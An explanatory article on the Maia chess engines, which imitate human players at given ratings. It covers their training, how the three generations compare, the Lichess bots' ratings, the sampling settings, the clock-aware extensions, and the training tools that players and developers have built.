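# Ashton Anderson's Maia chess engines as public bots and training tools

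## What Maia is and how it was released

Maia is a family of chess programs that predict the move a human player of a given strength would make, while most other chess programs look for the best move. Ashton Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, leads the project. His team presented Maia-1 in 2020, Maia-2 in 2024 and Maia-3 in 2026. Anyone can play against Maia on the project's website or on the free chess site Lichess, where it runs as a bot, an account labelled as played by a program. The models are also free to download.

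### Why weakened engines are a poor stand-in for people

A chess engine is a program that chooses or evaluates moves. Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, searches ahead through possible continuations, scores the positions it reaches and works back to the best move. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. It combines search with a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself. Both are far stronger than any human. CSSLab, Anderson's research group, says in its plain-language introduction to Maia-1 that engines had definitively passed all human players by 2005.

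That strength is of limited help to an ordinary player. An engine recommends the move it would play itself, and a club player may have no idea how to follow it up. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) complain in *Maia-2* that a learner can easily see how a near-perfect player would have improved on the game, but not how to reach that level. Full-strength engines are even worse as opponents, because they win every time. Chess sites therefore weaken them, usually by limiting how far ahead they can look. Players felt that the weakened engines were beatable but no more human. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) found no measurements of this, so they made their own in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, the paper that introduced Maia-1.

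The data came from Lichess, where people had played more than a billion games by 2020. The site publishes these games along with the players' ratings. A rating estimates a player's strength from results. It rises after a win, more so if the opponent was much stronger, and falls after a loss. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo, the best-known rating system. In 2020 the average Lichess rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly 75% of the time.

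McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which the program's first choice is the move the human played. They built nine test sets of 10,000 games each, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. They excluded the first ten half-moves of every game, since many players know their openings by heart, and moves by players with under 30 seconds left, who may be moving almost at random. About 500,000 positions remained in each set.

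They then ran Stockfish on these positions at 15 depth limits. It matched the human move only 33 to 41% of the time (CSSLab's introduction rounds this to 35–40%). More importantly, every version matched 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated ones, including the versions that sites would offer to a beginner. Accuracy also didn't change steadily with depth. At their best, the versions limited to depths 1, 5 and 15 matched 39.1%, 35.4% and 41.1% of moves. So the best Stockfish version for predicting a weak player's moves is the strongest one available, even though it plays vastly better chess than that player. CSSLab describes the weakened engine's play as "regular Stockfish chess with a lot of noise mixed in".

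Leela did better, matching up to 46% of human moves, but no version of it was specific to a particular level of player. One mid-strength version matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

### How Maia-1 learned

The team kept Leela's framework and changed what the network learned from. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe the procedure in enough detail to follow it step by step:

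1. Take Lichess games from 2017 to 2019 in which both players' ratings fall in the same 100-point band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Keep December 2019 aside for testing.
2. Drop the games at the fastest time controls, those with a minute or less per player. In the remaining games, cut everything after either player first has less than 30 seconds left.
3. For each band, draw twenty blocks of 200,000 games from each of the three years, which comes to 12 million games.
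4. Train a separate network on each band. The network receives the current position and the twelve half-moves before it, and it produces a probability for every move plus an estimate of who will win. The target is whatever the human played, good or bad, and training adjusts the network to give that move a higher probability.

The finished models do no search, because adding even a little lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Including the twelve half-moves of history raised accuracy by about 3 points.

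Unlike the weakened engines, each of the nine Maia networks was generally most accurate at or slightly above the rating band it was trained on, and less accurate on either side. The 1100 network's accuracy peaked at 50.8%, on players in the 1200s, and the 1900 network's at 52.9%, on players in the 1900s. Even the worst pairing, the 1900 network predicting 1100-rated players' moves, reached 46%, which equaled the best result for Leela or Stockfish at any rating.

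Maia predicts a little over half of human moves. No predictor could get close to 100%, because most positions occur only once in the whole record of games, and the same person may choose differently on seeing a position again. CSSLab concludes from the result that weaker players' mistakes are partly predictable. If weaker players differed from stronger ones only in making more random blunders, no model could have captured an "1100-rated style". When a player made a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia picked that exact mistake more than 25% of the time.

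The differences between Maia-1's rating levels are modest. The 1100 and 1900 networks chose the same move in 65% of positions, and neighbouring networks in the comparison agreed up to 79% of the time. Most of what Maia-1 learned is how people play in general, and a smaller part is specific to a rating.

### One model for all ratings

Training nine networks separately may make their predictions inconsistent across skill levels. They might predict that players at one level will handle a position correctly, players at the next level will blunder, and players one level higher will get it right again. People rarely improve like that, and a teaching tool built on such predictions would give strange advice.

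Maia-2 replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. Tang and colleagues trained it on 169 million games at the medium-length "rapid" time control and included extra games between players of unequal strength, which Maia-1's training had excluded. They could then hold a position fixed and vary the ratings. Changing the player's own rating altered the predicted move up to 22% of the time, and changing the opponent's rating altered it up to 6% of the time.

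To measure how consistent the predictions are across ratings, Tang and colleagues call a model monotonic on a position if the probability it gives the correct move only goes up as the rating goes up. Maia-2 was monotonic on 27% of sampled positions and Maia-1 on only 1%. The test is strict, since a tiny dip at a single rating fails it, and Maia-1's nine independent networks will produce tiny dips almost everywhere. A coarser test checks whether the model predicts an inferior move up to some rating and the best move from there on. Maia-2 passed that test on about 22% of positions and Maia-1 on 17%, a much narrower gap. Maia-2 is certainly smoother, but the jump from 1% to 27% probably overstates how erratic Maia-1's first choices were.

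Maia-2's gain in accuracy over Maia-1 also depends on how the two are compared. Averaged over three groups of players, Maia-2 scored 53.25% and the best single Maia-1 network scored 51.39%. Using the best of the three tested Maia-1 networks for each group raises Maia-1's average to about 52.4%, which cuts Maia-2's lead to less than one percentage point.

### Squares as tokens

Maia-3 has a new design, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present in *Chessformer*. It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer breaks its input into units called tokens and lets each one draw information from all the others. Maia-3 uses the 64 squares of the board as tokens, whereas a language model uses pieces of words. An added component, which Monroe and colleagues call geometric attention bias, adjusts how strongly each square draws on each other square, depending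 on the position. For a rook's square, for example, it can emphasise the squares a rook's move away. To predict a move, the network scores pairs of squares, one where the piece starts and one where it lands.

Each token records what stands on its square now and what stood there in the seven previous positions. Maia-2 had dropped this history because Tang and colleagues judged its influence small and wanted a model that could also handle puzzles and other isolated positions. Monroe and colleagues tested the effect of history on a small version of Maia-3. It scored 54.0% without history and 55.4% with seven past positions, and it did no better with thirty-one. History helped most for low-rated players.

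Ratings enter in a new way too. The network learns one list of numbers, e_weak, to stand for a rating of 0 and another, e_strong, for a rating of 5000. It represents any rating k as a blend of the two:

e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000.

A 1500-rated player is therefore 70% "weak" and 30% "strong", and a 1510-rated player gets a slightly different blend instead of falling into a band. Monroe and colleagues trained on blitz games (a few minutes per player) from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled to give equal weight to each 100-point step between 600 and 2600. In his Lichess post *Introducing Maia-3* (24 May 2026), Anderson says this range covers 99% of the skill spectrum.

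### The three generations on one test

The figures so far come from different sets of positions, so they cannot be used to rank the generations. To compare the generations, Monroe and colleagues used a test from a rival project. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built a human-like engine called Allie, which processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text. Their test set comes from 18,000 Lichess blitz games played in 2022, with roughly equal numbers at each rating level. After they removed the openings and the moves made with under 30 seconds left, 884,049 positions remained. To score Maia-1 fairly, they used whichever of its nine networks was closest to the players' ratings.

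| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | 57.1% | 79 million |
| Maia-3, medium | 56.6% | 23 million |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Maia-3, small | 55.4% | 5 million |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Maia-1, nearest network | 51.6% | 92 million across nine networks |

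On this test, Maia-1 and Maia-2 score almost the same, while Maia-3 is about 5 points ahead of both. (Monroe and colleagues list Maia-1 as a model without history, which conflicts with the 2020 description of its input.) Maia-3's largest gains over the best earlier model without search, up to 5 points, are for very strong players. Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy for low and middling ratings is close to a ceiling of around 50%, because play at those levels is inconsistent.

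In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, outside researchers Dziwniel and Lu (2026) reproduced Maia-3's reported accuracy of 57.1%. They then tested it on games from May 2026, all newer than its training data. Maia-3 scored 57.46% under its own filtering rules and 55.45% on the full set, which adds very fast games and moves made in time trouble. Their own model, which builds on the same architecture but also receives the clock times, scored higher on both, with 57.88% and 56.79%. Maia-3 was therefore the most accurate published predictor for about six months.

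### Releases and licences

The first bots were on Lichess by the time the Maia-1 paper appeared at a conference in August 2020. Three are named after the rating bands they were trained on (maia1 for 1100, maia5 for 1500 and maia9 for 1900), though all three play above those levels. A fourth account, MaiaMystery, was for experiments. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues presented all four to Lichess players and asked for feedback in a guest post on the site, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*.

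The code repository for CSSLab's Maia-1 paper, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, is unusually complete. It has the weights (a network's trained numbers) for all nine models, which run inside Leela's software, along with code for training a new Maia on any collection of games and scripts for rebuilding the original training sets from Lichess's public files. The software's GPL licence lets anyone use and change it, but requires those who distribute modified versions to share their source code on the same terms.

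For years, people encountered Maia mainly through the bots. The project's own website opened to everyone on 29 July 2025, when Anderson announced its open beta in a *Show HN* post on the forum Hacker News. Visitors to the site played against Maia-2. Maia-3 followed on 24 May 2026 and now powers the site.

Anderson's post describes Maia-3 as free and open source, and Monroe and colleagues write that they have released "all code and data". The public release falls somewhat short of that. *Maia3*, UofTCSSLab's collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers weights for the three sizes and several experimental variants from the paper. But the code repository, CSSLab's *Maia-3*, describes its contents as inference code, meaning code for running a finished model. The information page for the small model, CSSLab's *Maia3-5M*, refers readers to a script in that repository for the network's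 settings, but a user reported in *Possible broken reference to ablate_size.sh in the Maia3-5M model card* that the script does not appear to be there. Outsiders can therefore run Maia-3 easily, but they have no ready-made kit for retraining it, as they do for Maia-1. Retraining is still possible, since the Lichess games are public and the paper gives the training settings. Dziwniel and Lu trained their own models on the same architecture, each on a single consumer graphics card.

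CSSLab's page for the large Maia-3 model, *Maia3-79M*, lists its licence as AGPLv3. This stricter relative of the GPL requires anyone who modifies the software and offers it to users over a network, as a chess website would, to make the modified source code available to them. The page for the small model gives a licence only for the paper and refers readers to the repository for the code and weights, but the repository's instructions do not name a licence. Developers who build on the small model, which the lab recommends for a first try, have to assume that the same terms apply or ask the lab.

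## How a Maia bot plays, and where it differs from a human opponent

### From a position to a move

On a Maia bot's turn, the software passes the current position to the network, which returns a probability for every legal move, perhaps 50% for a knight move and 2% for a queen retreat. A rule outside the network then uses those probabilities to choose a move. This rule has a large effect on how strong and how varied the bot's play is.

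Maia-1 runs inside Leela's software, which normally searches. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues tell users to switch search off with the command "go nodes 1", which limits the program to evaluating the current position once. The program then plays the network's most likely move. This choice is not random, so opponents who make the same moves get the same replies. To vary their games, the Lichess bots begin from an opening book, a stored collection of opening moves, but their replies are fixed again once a game leaves the book.

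Maia-3 leaves more of this to the user. CSSLab's instructions give separate settings for the rating of the player to move and the rating of the opponent, so the program can imitate a 1200-rated player facing an equal or facing someone far stronger. Two further settings, temperature and top-p, control the choice of move. The usual formula for temperature is

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T),

where p_i is the probability the network gives to move i, T is the temperature and q_i is the chance that the bot plays the move. At T = 1 the bot samples from the network's predictions as they stand. Lower temperatures favour the likely moves and higher ones even out the odds. The formula breaks down at T = 0, where Maia-3 simply plays the most likely move. Top-p works differently: the software keeps the most likely moves until their combined probability reaches the threshold, then discards the rest.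 A threshold of 1 keeps everything.

Here is how the settings would change an invented position with four legal moves (rounded figures):

| Setting | Move A | Move B | Move C | Move D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 (the network's own prediction) | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 68% | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| Temperature 2 | 38% | 29% | 21% | 12% |
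| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 53% | 32% | 16% | 0% |

### The committee effect

Always playing the most likely move tends to make a Maia bot stronger than the people it imitates, even though it gives the highest move-matching accuracy. Anderson and colleagues compare playing the 1100 network to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", where each member makes their own odd mistakes but the others outvote them.

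Suppose, for example, that in each of three positions 40% of players find the right move and the other 60% split evenly among three errors. If the positions are independent, a player gets all three right 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time. A bot that always plays the most likely move gets all three right every time, because the right move is the most popular choice in each position.

The effect reverses when the most popular move is a mistake. The bot makes few of the errors that are peculiar to individual players, but it makes all of the common ones. If 45% of players fall into a trap and 40% avoid it, the bot falls into it every time. Anderson and colleagues show a real position with a tempting but wrong pawn move. The Maia-1 networks predict that people stop playing this move at a rating of around 1500, so the networks below that level would repeat the mistake in every game that reached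 the position.

Sampling at temperature 1 removes the committee effect. In the three-position example, the bot would succeed 6.4% of the time, just like the player. But sampling also means the bot sometimes plays moves that the model considers unlikely. Marcus Buffett, who built a rival bot called Chessbook-1, gives the extreme case of a model that puts 95% on the right move in every position and 5% on weird blunders in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (2026). Over a 40-move game, that comes to two blunders on average, and only about 13% of games would have none. Move-matching accuracy would not reflect this fault, because the model's first choice is always right. A top-p threshold of 0.9 would remove these blunders, but also many of the rare mistakes that real people make.

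### The ratings the bots have earned

Anderson and colleagues wrote in 2020 that each Maia plays above the rating range it was trained on. The bots' own Lichess ratings put this to the test. Lichess keeps a separate rating for each speed of play, from bullet (under three minutes per player) through blitz and rapid to classical, the slowest. These are figures from the bots' profiles in May and June 2024:

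| Bot | Training band | Bullet | Blitz | Rapid | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maia1 | 1100s | 1520 | 1432–1459 | 1510–1530 | 1576–1582 |
| maia5 | 1500s | 1657–1686 | 1498 | 1662 | – |
| maia9 | 1900s | – | 1644 | 1751–1782 | – |

Maia1 is rated well above its target of 1100. Lichess rated it 1432 in blitz and 1582 in classical, which is 330 to 480 points higher. Maia5 was on its target of 1500 in blitz, where Lichess rated it 1498, but above it in rapid, where its Lichess profile showed 1662. Maia9 is rated below its target of 1900. Lichess rated it 1782 in rapid and 1644 in blitz in June 2024, and 1686 in blitz in April 2026. An undated post in the forum thread *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating* puts it at around 1770 in blitz, so its blitz rating has varied but is still well below 1900.

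The bots are also much closer in strength than their target ratings suggest. The targets span 800 points from maia1 to maia9, but in 2024 the bots' blitz ratings spanned about 200 points and their rapid ratings about 250. This is consistent with the large overlap between the moves the 1100 and 1900 networks choose.

Why maia9 falls short is unclear, but the lack of search may be one reason. Strong players calculate, and a network that evaluates each position only once may copy their habits better than their calculations. The Lichess blog post *Common bugs of Lichess bots* describes maia9_10n, a version that searches ten positions instead of one, as significantly stronger. But search would also make the bot less like a person, since it lowered Maia-1's accuracy at predicting human moves. The same post shows maia9 repeating moves in a completely winning position until the game was drawn. If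 that happens often, it would lower the bot's rating.

Other explanations involve the opponents. A player who finds a winning line against a bot with fixed replies may be able to repeat it. The bots also play whoever challenges them, including other bots and people whose ratings Lichess still marks as provisional, so their ratings may not be quite comparable to those of people who are paired automatically. There is little evidence for any of these explanations, and they could all be true.

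### Equal accuracy, unequal strength

A model that predicts human moves well can still play at the wrong strength. Buffett compared the large Maia-3 with Chessbook-1 and Allie 2.0. Allie 2.0 is a newer version of Allie with 5.6 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as Maia-3. The test games came from September 2026, after the training data for all three models ended.

On 28,000 blitz positions without time scrambles, the models tied at predicting human moves, with Allie 2.0 matching 57.5% and Maia-3 and Chessbook-1 each matching 57.3%. Buffett also measured the probability each model gave to the move the person played, which matters more for a bot that samples its moves. The geometric mean of these probabilities was 27.9% for Allie 2.0, 27.6% for Maia-3 and 27.3% for Chessbook-1. For Maia-3, it rose from 19.4% for players rated 600–1000 to 33.8% for players above 2600. Beginners are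 the hardest to predict by both measures.

The models differed in how well they matched the strength of the players they imitate. On a scale from 0 to 100, Buffett graded Chessbook-1 at 81, Maia-3 at 56 and Allie 2.0 at 48. Buffett found that Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings and that Allie 2.0 misses its target strength at both low and high ratings. These grades need an outside check, since Buffett built Chessbook-1 and designed the scale. The tie on prediction is easier to accept because it doesn't favour Chessbook-1.

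Search is one way to correct a bot's strength. Zhang and colleagues gave the original Allie a form of search that looks further ahead in positions where a person would think for longer. In online games against players rated from 1000 to 2600, the average gap between its strength and theirs was 49 Elo points, much smaller than without search. This result seems at odds with Buffett's low grade for Allie 2.0, although the two tests involved different versions of the model.

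### The clock

Maia-3 does not receive the time left on the clock, so given the same board and history, it predicts the same moves for a player with three minutes left as for one with three seconds. Humans play worse when short of time. Dziwniel and Lu found that human moves fell below Stockfish's best move by an average of 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) when players had more than half their starting time left, and by 136 when they had less than 5%.

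Their own model keeps Maia-3's architecture and adds four tokens to the 64 that represent the squares. One token holds the time control, two hold the players' remaining times, and the fourth summarises how long the players took over the last eight half-moves. The network can use these tokens just as it can use the square tokens, so its predictions can change as time runs out.

To isolate the effect of the clock, Dziwniel and Lu trained two medium-sized models on the same games for the same number of steps, giving one the clock data and the other zeros. On about 1.5 million positions from May 2026, the clock-aware model was 0.73 percentage points more accurate overall and 2.45 points more accurate when less than 5% of the starting time was left.

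Dziwniel and Lu also trained a larger clock-aware model and compared it with the large Maia-3. Their model led by 1.34 points overall and by 4.92 points in severe time pressure, positions that Maia-3's training had left out. Because the two models' training also differs in other ways, they tested their model again with each position's changing clock data replaced by data from a random position at the same time control. This removed 4.3 of the 4.9 points in severe time pressure, which is good evidence that most of the lead there came from the clock data.

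For a human opponent, it matters more whether the bot's play gets worse when a person's would. Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves at temperature 1 from the two medium-sized models, on positions where the players had been in severe time pressure. The players had blundered on 11.6% of these positions. The clock-aware model blundered on 11.4% and the clock-blind model on 9.5%. When the researchers kept the boards the same but gave the clock-aware model data from comfortable clock situations, its rate dropped to 9.0%. When players had plenty of time, the clock-blind model played slightly worse than they did. Without the clock, it could only learn an average of calm and hurried play.

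Dziwniel and Lu did not report a blunder rate for Maia-3 itself, which is a different model from the clock-blind twin. Maia-3 was not trained on time scrambles, as the twin was. It is unlikely to get worse in time trouble as people do, but no one has measured how much its play there differs from theirs.

Maia-3 does not predict how long to wait before moving, so whoever runs the bot has to choose the delays. In severe time pressure, people took 1.2 seconds per move on average, while the clock-aware model predicted 1.3 seconds and the twin 3.1. A bot that followed the twin's predictions would keep pausing in a time scramble, and its opponent might well notice. But Dziwniel and Lu worked only from recorded games and have not tested whether their model seems more human to people playing against it.

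### What a low-rated Maia-2 still represents

A beginner often misses a threat because they don't know the pattern. A bot set to a beginner's rating makes similar mistakes, but perhaps for a different reason. *Playing Dumb* (2026), by Jiao, Eilender and two colleagues, including Anderson, investigates why in Maia-2, where the researchers could change the rating while keeping the position and the network's weights the same.

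Researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but plays the best move at some higher one. A blunder here means a move that lowers the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. The researchers chose 172 chess concepts that a computer can check on the board, such as a threat to a particular piece. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether the concept is present.

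The probes did no worse at low rating settings than at high ones. Their average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied by about half a percentage point across the 11 settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked at the others. So a low setting doesn't remove the network's chess knowledge, and the information about a threat is still there when the network predicts a move that ignores the threat.

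Jiao and colleagues next tested whether that information was enough to produce good moves. They froze the rest of the network and retrained only the output layer, which turns the internal activity into move probabilities, making a separate one for each of 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions. On new positions involving the same concept, accuracy at finding the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8% for ratings below 1200. When they trained the output layer only on the network's activity at the highest rating setting, accuracy for ratings below 1200 was still 80.0%.

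These are large jumps, but the researchers had picked positions that Maia-2 already solves at higher ratings. The retrained layers also mostly did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts, so swapping in one new layer can't turn a low-rated Maia-2 into a strong player. The 172 concepts describe the current position and leave out longer plans.

Even so, the result makes sense for a network trained to predict human moves. Representing an attack on the queen helps the network predict that a 1100-rated player will overlook it. The bot can therefore play like a beginner without accurately modeling what a beginner knows. Jiao and colleagues make a similar point about education, where a simulated student that makes a novice's mistakes may not reflect what real students know.

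### Can people tell?

Few researchers have tested whether players can tell a Maia bot from a human opponent. *Turing Tests in Chess* (Eisma, Koerts and de Winter, 2024) tested 24 players whose average Lichess blitz rating was about 1560. Each played eight five-minute games, two against each of four hidden opponents: a person rated about 1136, maia1's network, a weakened Stockfish and a full-strength Stockfish. The games started from level positions at move ten, and an experimenter entered the opponent's moves about every ten seconds. After each game the participants said whether they had faced a human or an engine.

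| Opponent | Games judged human, out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Person | 34 |
| Maia-1 (1100 network) | 33 |
| Weakened Stockfish | 18 |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 12 |

Maia passed for human practically as well as the person did. Stronger participants seemed more likely to take it for a human, though with only 24 people that pattern could be chance. Differences in playing strength also make the result harder to interpret. The participants usually beat both Maia and the person and usually lost to both versions of Stockfish, so some may have taken a weak opponent for a human. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend a test with evenly matched opponents. The fixed ten seconds per move also hid any difference in timing, and the varied starting positions hid Maia-1's tendency to repeat itself.

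An informal test with about five players, described in the Chess.com blog post *Can You Tell if You're Playing a Bot?*, suggests other signs that can expose the bot. One participant decided Maia was the bot because it played to the end, reasoning that bots don't resign. Another became suspicious when Maia, a queen ahead, played a good tactic and then allowed checkmate in one move. A third noticed that it didn't speed up when short of time, but the blogger took the blame for that, having relayed the moves by hand.

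Anderson and colleagues announced plans in 2020 to release their own Turing tests. The project's website now has one called Bot-or-Not, in which visitors look through a game and, as Maia Chess puts it, "guess which player was the bot". Visitors can't try out moves against the bot in this test. The team does not appear to have published any results from it. *Human-AI Collaboration for Chess*, the site's overview of the project, lists seven papers, none of them about Bot-or-Not.

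## How players, coaches and developers use Maia

### Practice games

The simplest way to use Maia is to play against it. A player challenges one of the bots on Lichess, or picks a rating on the project's website, and plays a normal game without advice. Any benefit comes from facing the plans and mistakes that people at the chosen level make.

In a blog post, *Maia Chess*, the Lichess player mullerrj explains why they chose maia9. They first played 60 games against Power Fritz 18, a commercial program, and scored about 8%. They then played level 4 of Lichess's eight Stockfish levels, which they rate at 1700. Although those games were roughly even, mullerrj switched to maia9 because the Maia team's figures showed that it matched human moves more often than weakened Stockfish did.

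The player mullerrj reports winning 42% of 33 games against maia9, then rated 1728 in classical games, though the tally in the post adds up to 34. That win rate is no better than mullerrj's results against Stockfish. Still, mullerrj mostly describes enjoying the games, though some of the bot's blunders were so bad that the wins felt undeserved. In a later post, *Maia9 BOT First Impression*, mullerrj still calls maia9 more human-like than the Stockfish levels. The post describes a win after a big blunder on move 23, then two losses in early 2024 in which the bot gave away only 20 centipawns per move on average.

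In an interview with Will Knight of WIRED, quoted in Freethink's *Meet the chess AI you might actually beat*, the British grandmaster Matthew Sadler called a training partner like Maia "a lovely idea" and said club players badly need "engines that talk their language". Sadler was commenting on the concept and did not claim to have trained anyone with Maia.

### Openings, endgames and Hand and Brain

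The website also offers opening drills, for which the user chooses the openings, the opponent's rating, and the length and number of drills. According to Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia Platform v1* (2025), each drill starts where the opening ends, and the user plays on against Maia. Afterwards the site grades each move, plots Stockfish's evaluation over the game, picks out the critical decisions and estimates the rating the user played at. The drills practise a stage that memorising openings leaves out, when the opponent stops following the book and the player has to find a plan.

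The announcement describes no matching drill for endgames. *Engine sparring*, a post on the 64squares blog, points out that a won endgame is hard to practise against an ordinary engine. Every move loses for the engine, so it may give its queen away. A Maia opponent should put up more natural resistance, because people in lost positions usually keep setting problems. But the games used to train Maia are cut off when a player runs short of time, which removes many real endgames, and nobody seems to have compared Maia with an ordinary engine as an endgame opponent. A strong engine is fine for practising defence. The same post mentions the chess master Andy Lee, who tried to hold one tricky endgame against an engine day after day.

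Hand and Brain is a team game in which one partner, the "brain", names a type of piece on each turn, such as a knight. The other, the "hand", decides which knight to move and where. The partners may not discuss the move. On the website, a person teams up with Maia, according to Anderson's Hacker News post. When the person plays the hand, the piece type Maia names is a hint, and the person has to work out the reason for it. The hint points to a likely human move, so it may be wrong.

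*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), a paper from Anderson's group, studies how strong programs can work with weaker partners. Maia's 1100 network, trained on players at roughly the 20th percentile on Lichess, serves as the weaker partner.

### Reading a game with two engines

Users can load a game or a single position for analysis and try alternative moves at any point. The site's displays combine Stockfish's evaluation of each move with Maia's estimate of the probability that a player of a chosen rating would play it.

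The Moves by Rating graph has a line for each candidate move, showing how its probability changes as the rating rises. An example from Maia Chess' *Introducing Maia* (2020) shows what a player can read from it. White is winning and has a tempting pawn push to b6, which attacks Black's queen, but the queen can then capture on c5 and most of White's advantage disappears. The right move is to capture on a6 with the same pawn, which forces lines open on that side of the board. The Maia-1 networks for ratings 1100 to 1400 predict the push, and those for 1500 to 1900 predict the capture.

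On a graph, the two lines would cross at around 1500, where the better move, the capture, becomes more popular than the pawn push. Plenty of players above that rating may still push the pawn. A 1300-rated player who pushed it would learn that this is a typical mistake at that level and that somewhat stronger players tend to find the capture. Such switches are common, and Jiao and colleagues collected more than a million positions with them.

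The blunder meter adds up the probabilities of good, okay and bad moves. Suppose a position has five legal moves with the invented figures below. "Cost" is how far a move lowers the player's chance of winning compared with the best move.

| Move | Cost (percentage points) | Probability at 1300 | Probability at 1700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30% | 48% |
| B | 2 | 15% | 20% |
| C | 6 | 15% | 14% |
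| D | 18 | 33% | 13% |
| E | 35 | 7% | 5% |

The announcement gives no thresholds for the meter. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg count a loss of 10 points or more as a blunder. If "bad" means a loss of that size and "good" means a loss of less than 5 points, the meter reads 45% good, 15% okay and 40% bad at 1300, and 68% good, 14% okay and 18% bad at 1700.

The most likely move at 1300 is D, a blunder, but 60% of players at that level would avoid blundering. Showing only Maia's first choice would make the position look worse for them than it is. The meter also helps players judge how difficult a position is. A 1300-rated player who blundered here has less reason to be embarrassed than a 1700-rated player who did the same.

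The move map shows the same information as a scatter plot of each move's popularity against its quality. Move D would stand out as both popular and bad, the combination that makes a good trap.

A human evaluation bar extends these displays from single moves to the whole position. Stockfish's evaluation assumes strong play from both sides. Maia's networks were trained on games between people to estimate the winner, so their estimate accounts for the mistakes players are likely to make. When Stockfish rates a position as winning but the human estimate is close to even, the win is probably hard for people to achieve.

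### Which mistakes are worth studying

The team's main evidence for Maia as a teacher is that Maia-1 predicted the exact mistake in more than a quarter of terrible blunders. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted moves by how much they lowered the player's chance of winning, then checked how often each model's first choice was the move played. All the models did worse on bad moves, which are harder to predict, but the Maia networks beat the Leela versions on moves of almost every quality, including large errors.

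Anderson and colleagues suggest that Maia could separate the predictable blunders in a player's games from the random ones, so the player would know which recurring mistakes to work on. Anderson told the University of Toronto that ordinary engines list every error but "can't separate out what you should work on".

The 25% figure doesn't support a claim this strong, because it covers only positions where the person blundered. It leaves out false alarms, where Maia predicts a blunder and the person plays well. The remaining blunders aren't necessarily random. If Maia gives the right move a 35% probability and a blunder 33%, its top prediction misses a blunder that a third of players would make. Maia's full probabilities are a better guide than sorting blunders into predictable and random.

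Even a clearly predictable mistake may not be the best one to study. In the invented position, 1300-rated players lose an average of 0.33 × 18 = 5.9 points to move D and 0.07 × 35 = 2.5 points to move E, so the more common mistake matters more. But a rarer mistake could easily matter more in another position. If 40% of players make an error that loses 3 points, the average loss is 1.2 points, but if 10% make one that loses 40 points, the average loss is 4. How often such positions come up also matters.

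The website's graph for the pawn push shows that stronger players avoid it, but not what they learned. They may simply check the opponent's captures before moving. If so, practising that habit would help in every game, far more often than studying this pawn structure. If the graph shows a mistake's probability falling steeply just above a player's own rating, that is a reasonable sign that the player can soon fix it. It isn't proof, because the graph compares different people and doesn't follow anyone as they improve.

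### Tools by other developers

The outside tool *blunder.clinic, dont blunder* selects mistakes in almost the opposite way. Its developer wanted puzzles that a player could realistically solve, so it uses real Lichess positions where someone blundered but Maia-2 predicts that many players of the same rating would find the best move. Maia-2 gives the best move a probability above roughly 75% in "easy" puzzles, about 55–70% in "medium" and 40–50% in "hard". The site discards positions where Maia gave the blunder a probability of 5% or less, since those blunders may be misclicks. Most of the remaining mistakes are ones that a minority of the player's peers make.

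Users get six positions a day at the 1200, 1500 or 1800 level and have to avoid blundering. A position may contain no tactic, which makes the exercise more like a real game than an ordinary puzzle is. A move passes if it lowers winning chances by no more than 4%, and the site then shows the likely alternatives with their probabilities and evaluations.

Setting the puzzles' difficulty took some trial and error. At first, a puzzle counted as "hard" if Maia assigned the best move a probability below 25%, but even players rated above 2000 did not consistently get perfect scores on the puzzles for 1200-rated players. Maia's probabilities evidently need testing on people before they are used as difficulty labels.

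Chessboard Magic, a study site by the developer Toan Hoang (HollowLeaf on Lichess), uses Maia for opening preparation. In *Integrating Maia2 (The Human-Like Chess Engine) into My Chess Application*, Hoang explains how the model runs in the user's web browser. Users can see Maia-2's predictions while studying or play against the move it predicts as most likely. Because the model runs on the user's device, Hoang doesn't pay for servers.

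Hoang's second use is finding gaps in a repertoire, the set of openings a player has prepared with an answer to each expected reply. *Using Maia and Leela Chess Zero to Find Repertoire Gaps* describes a program that uses Maia to predict what people would play in each position of the repertoire. The program flags any likely reply for which the player has no answer, and Leela then evaluates how good that reply is. The usual method would be to count moves in Lichess's public game files, which take up roughly 30 gigabytes a month, and look up perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 positions for each user. Lichess's own lookup service limits bulk requests.

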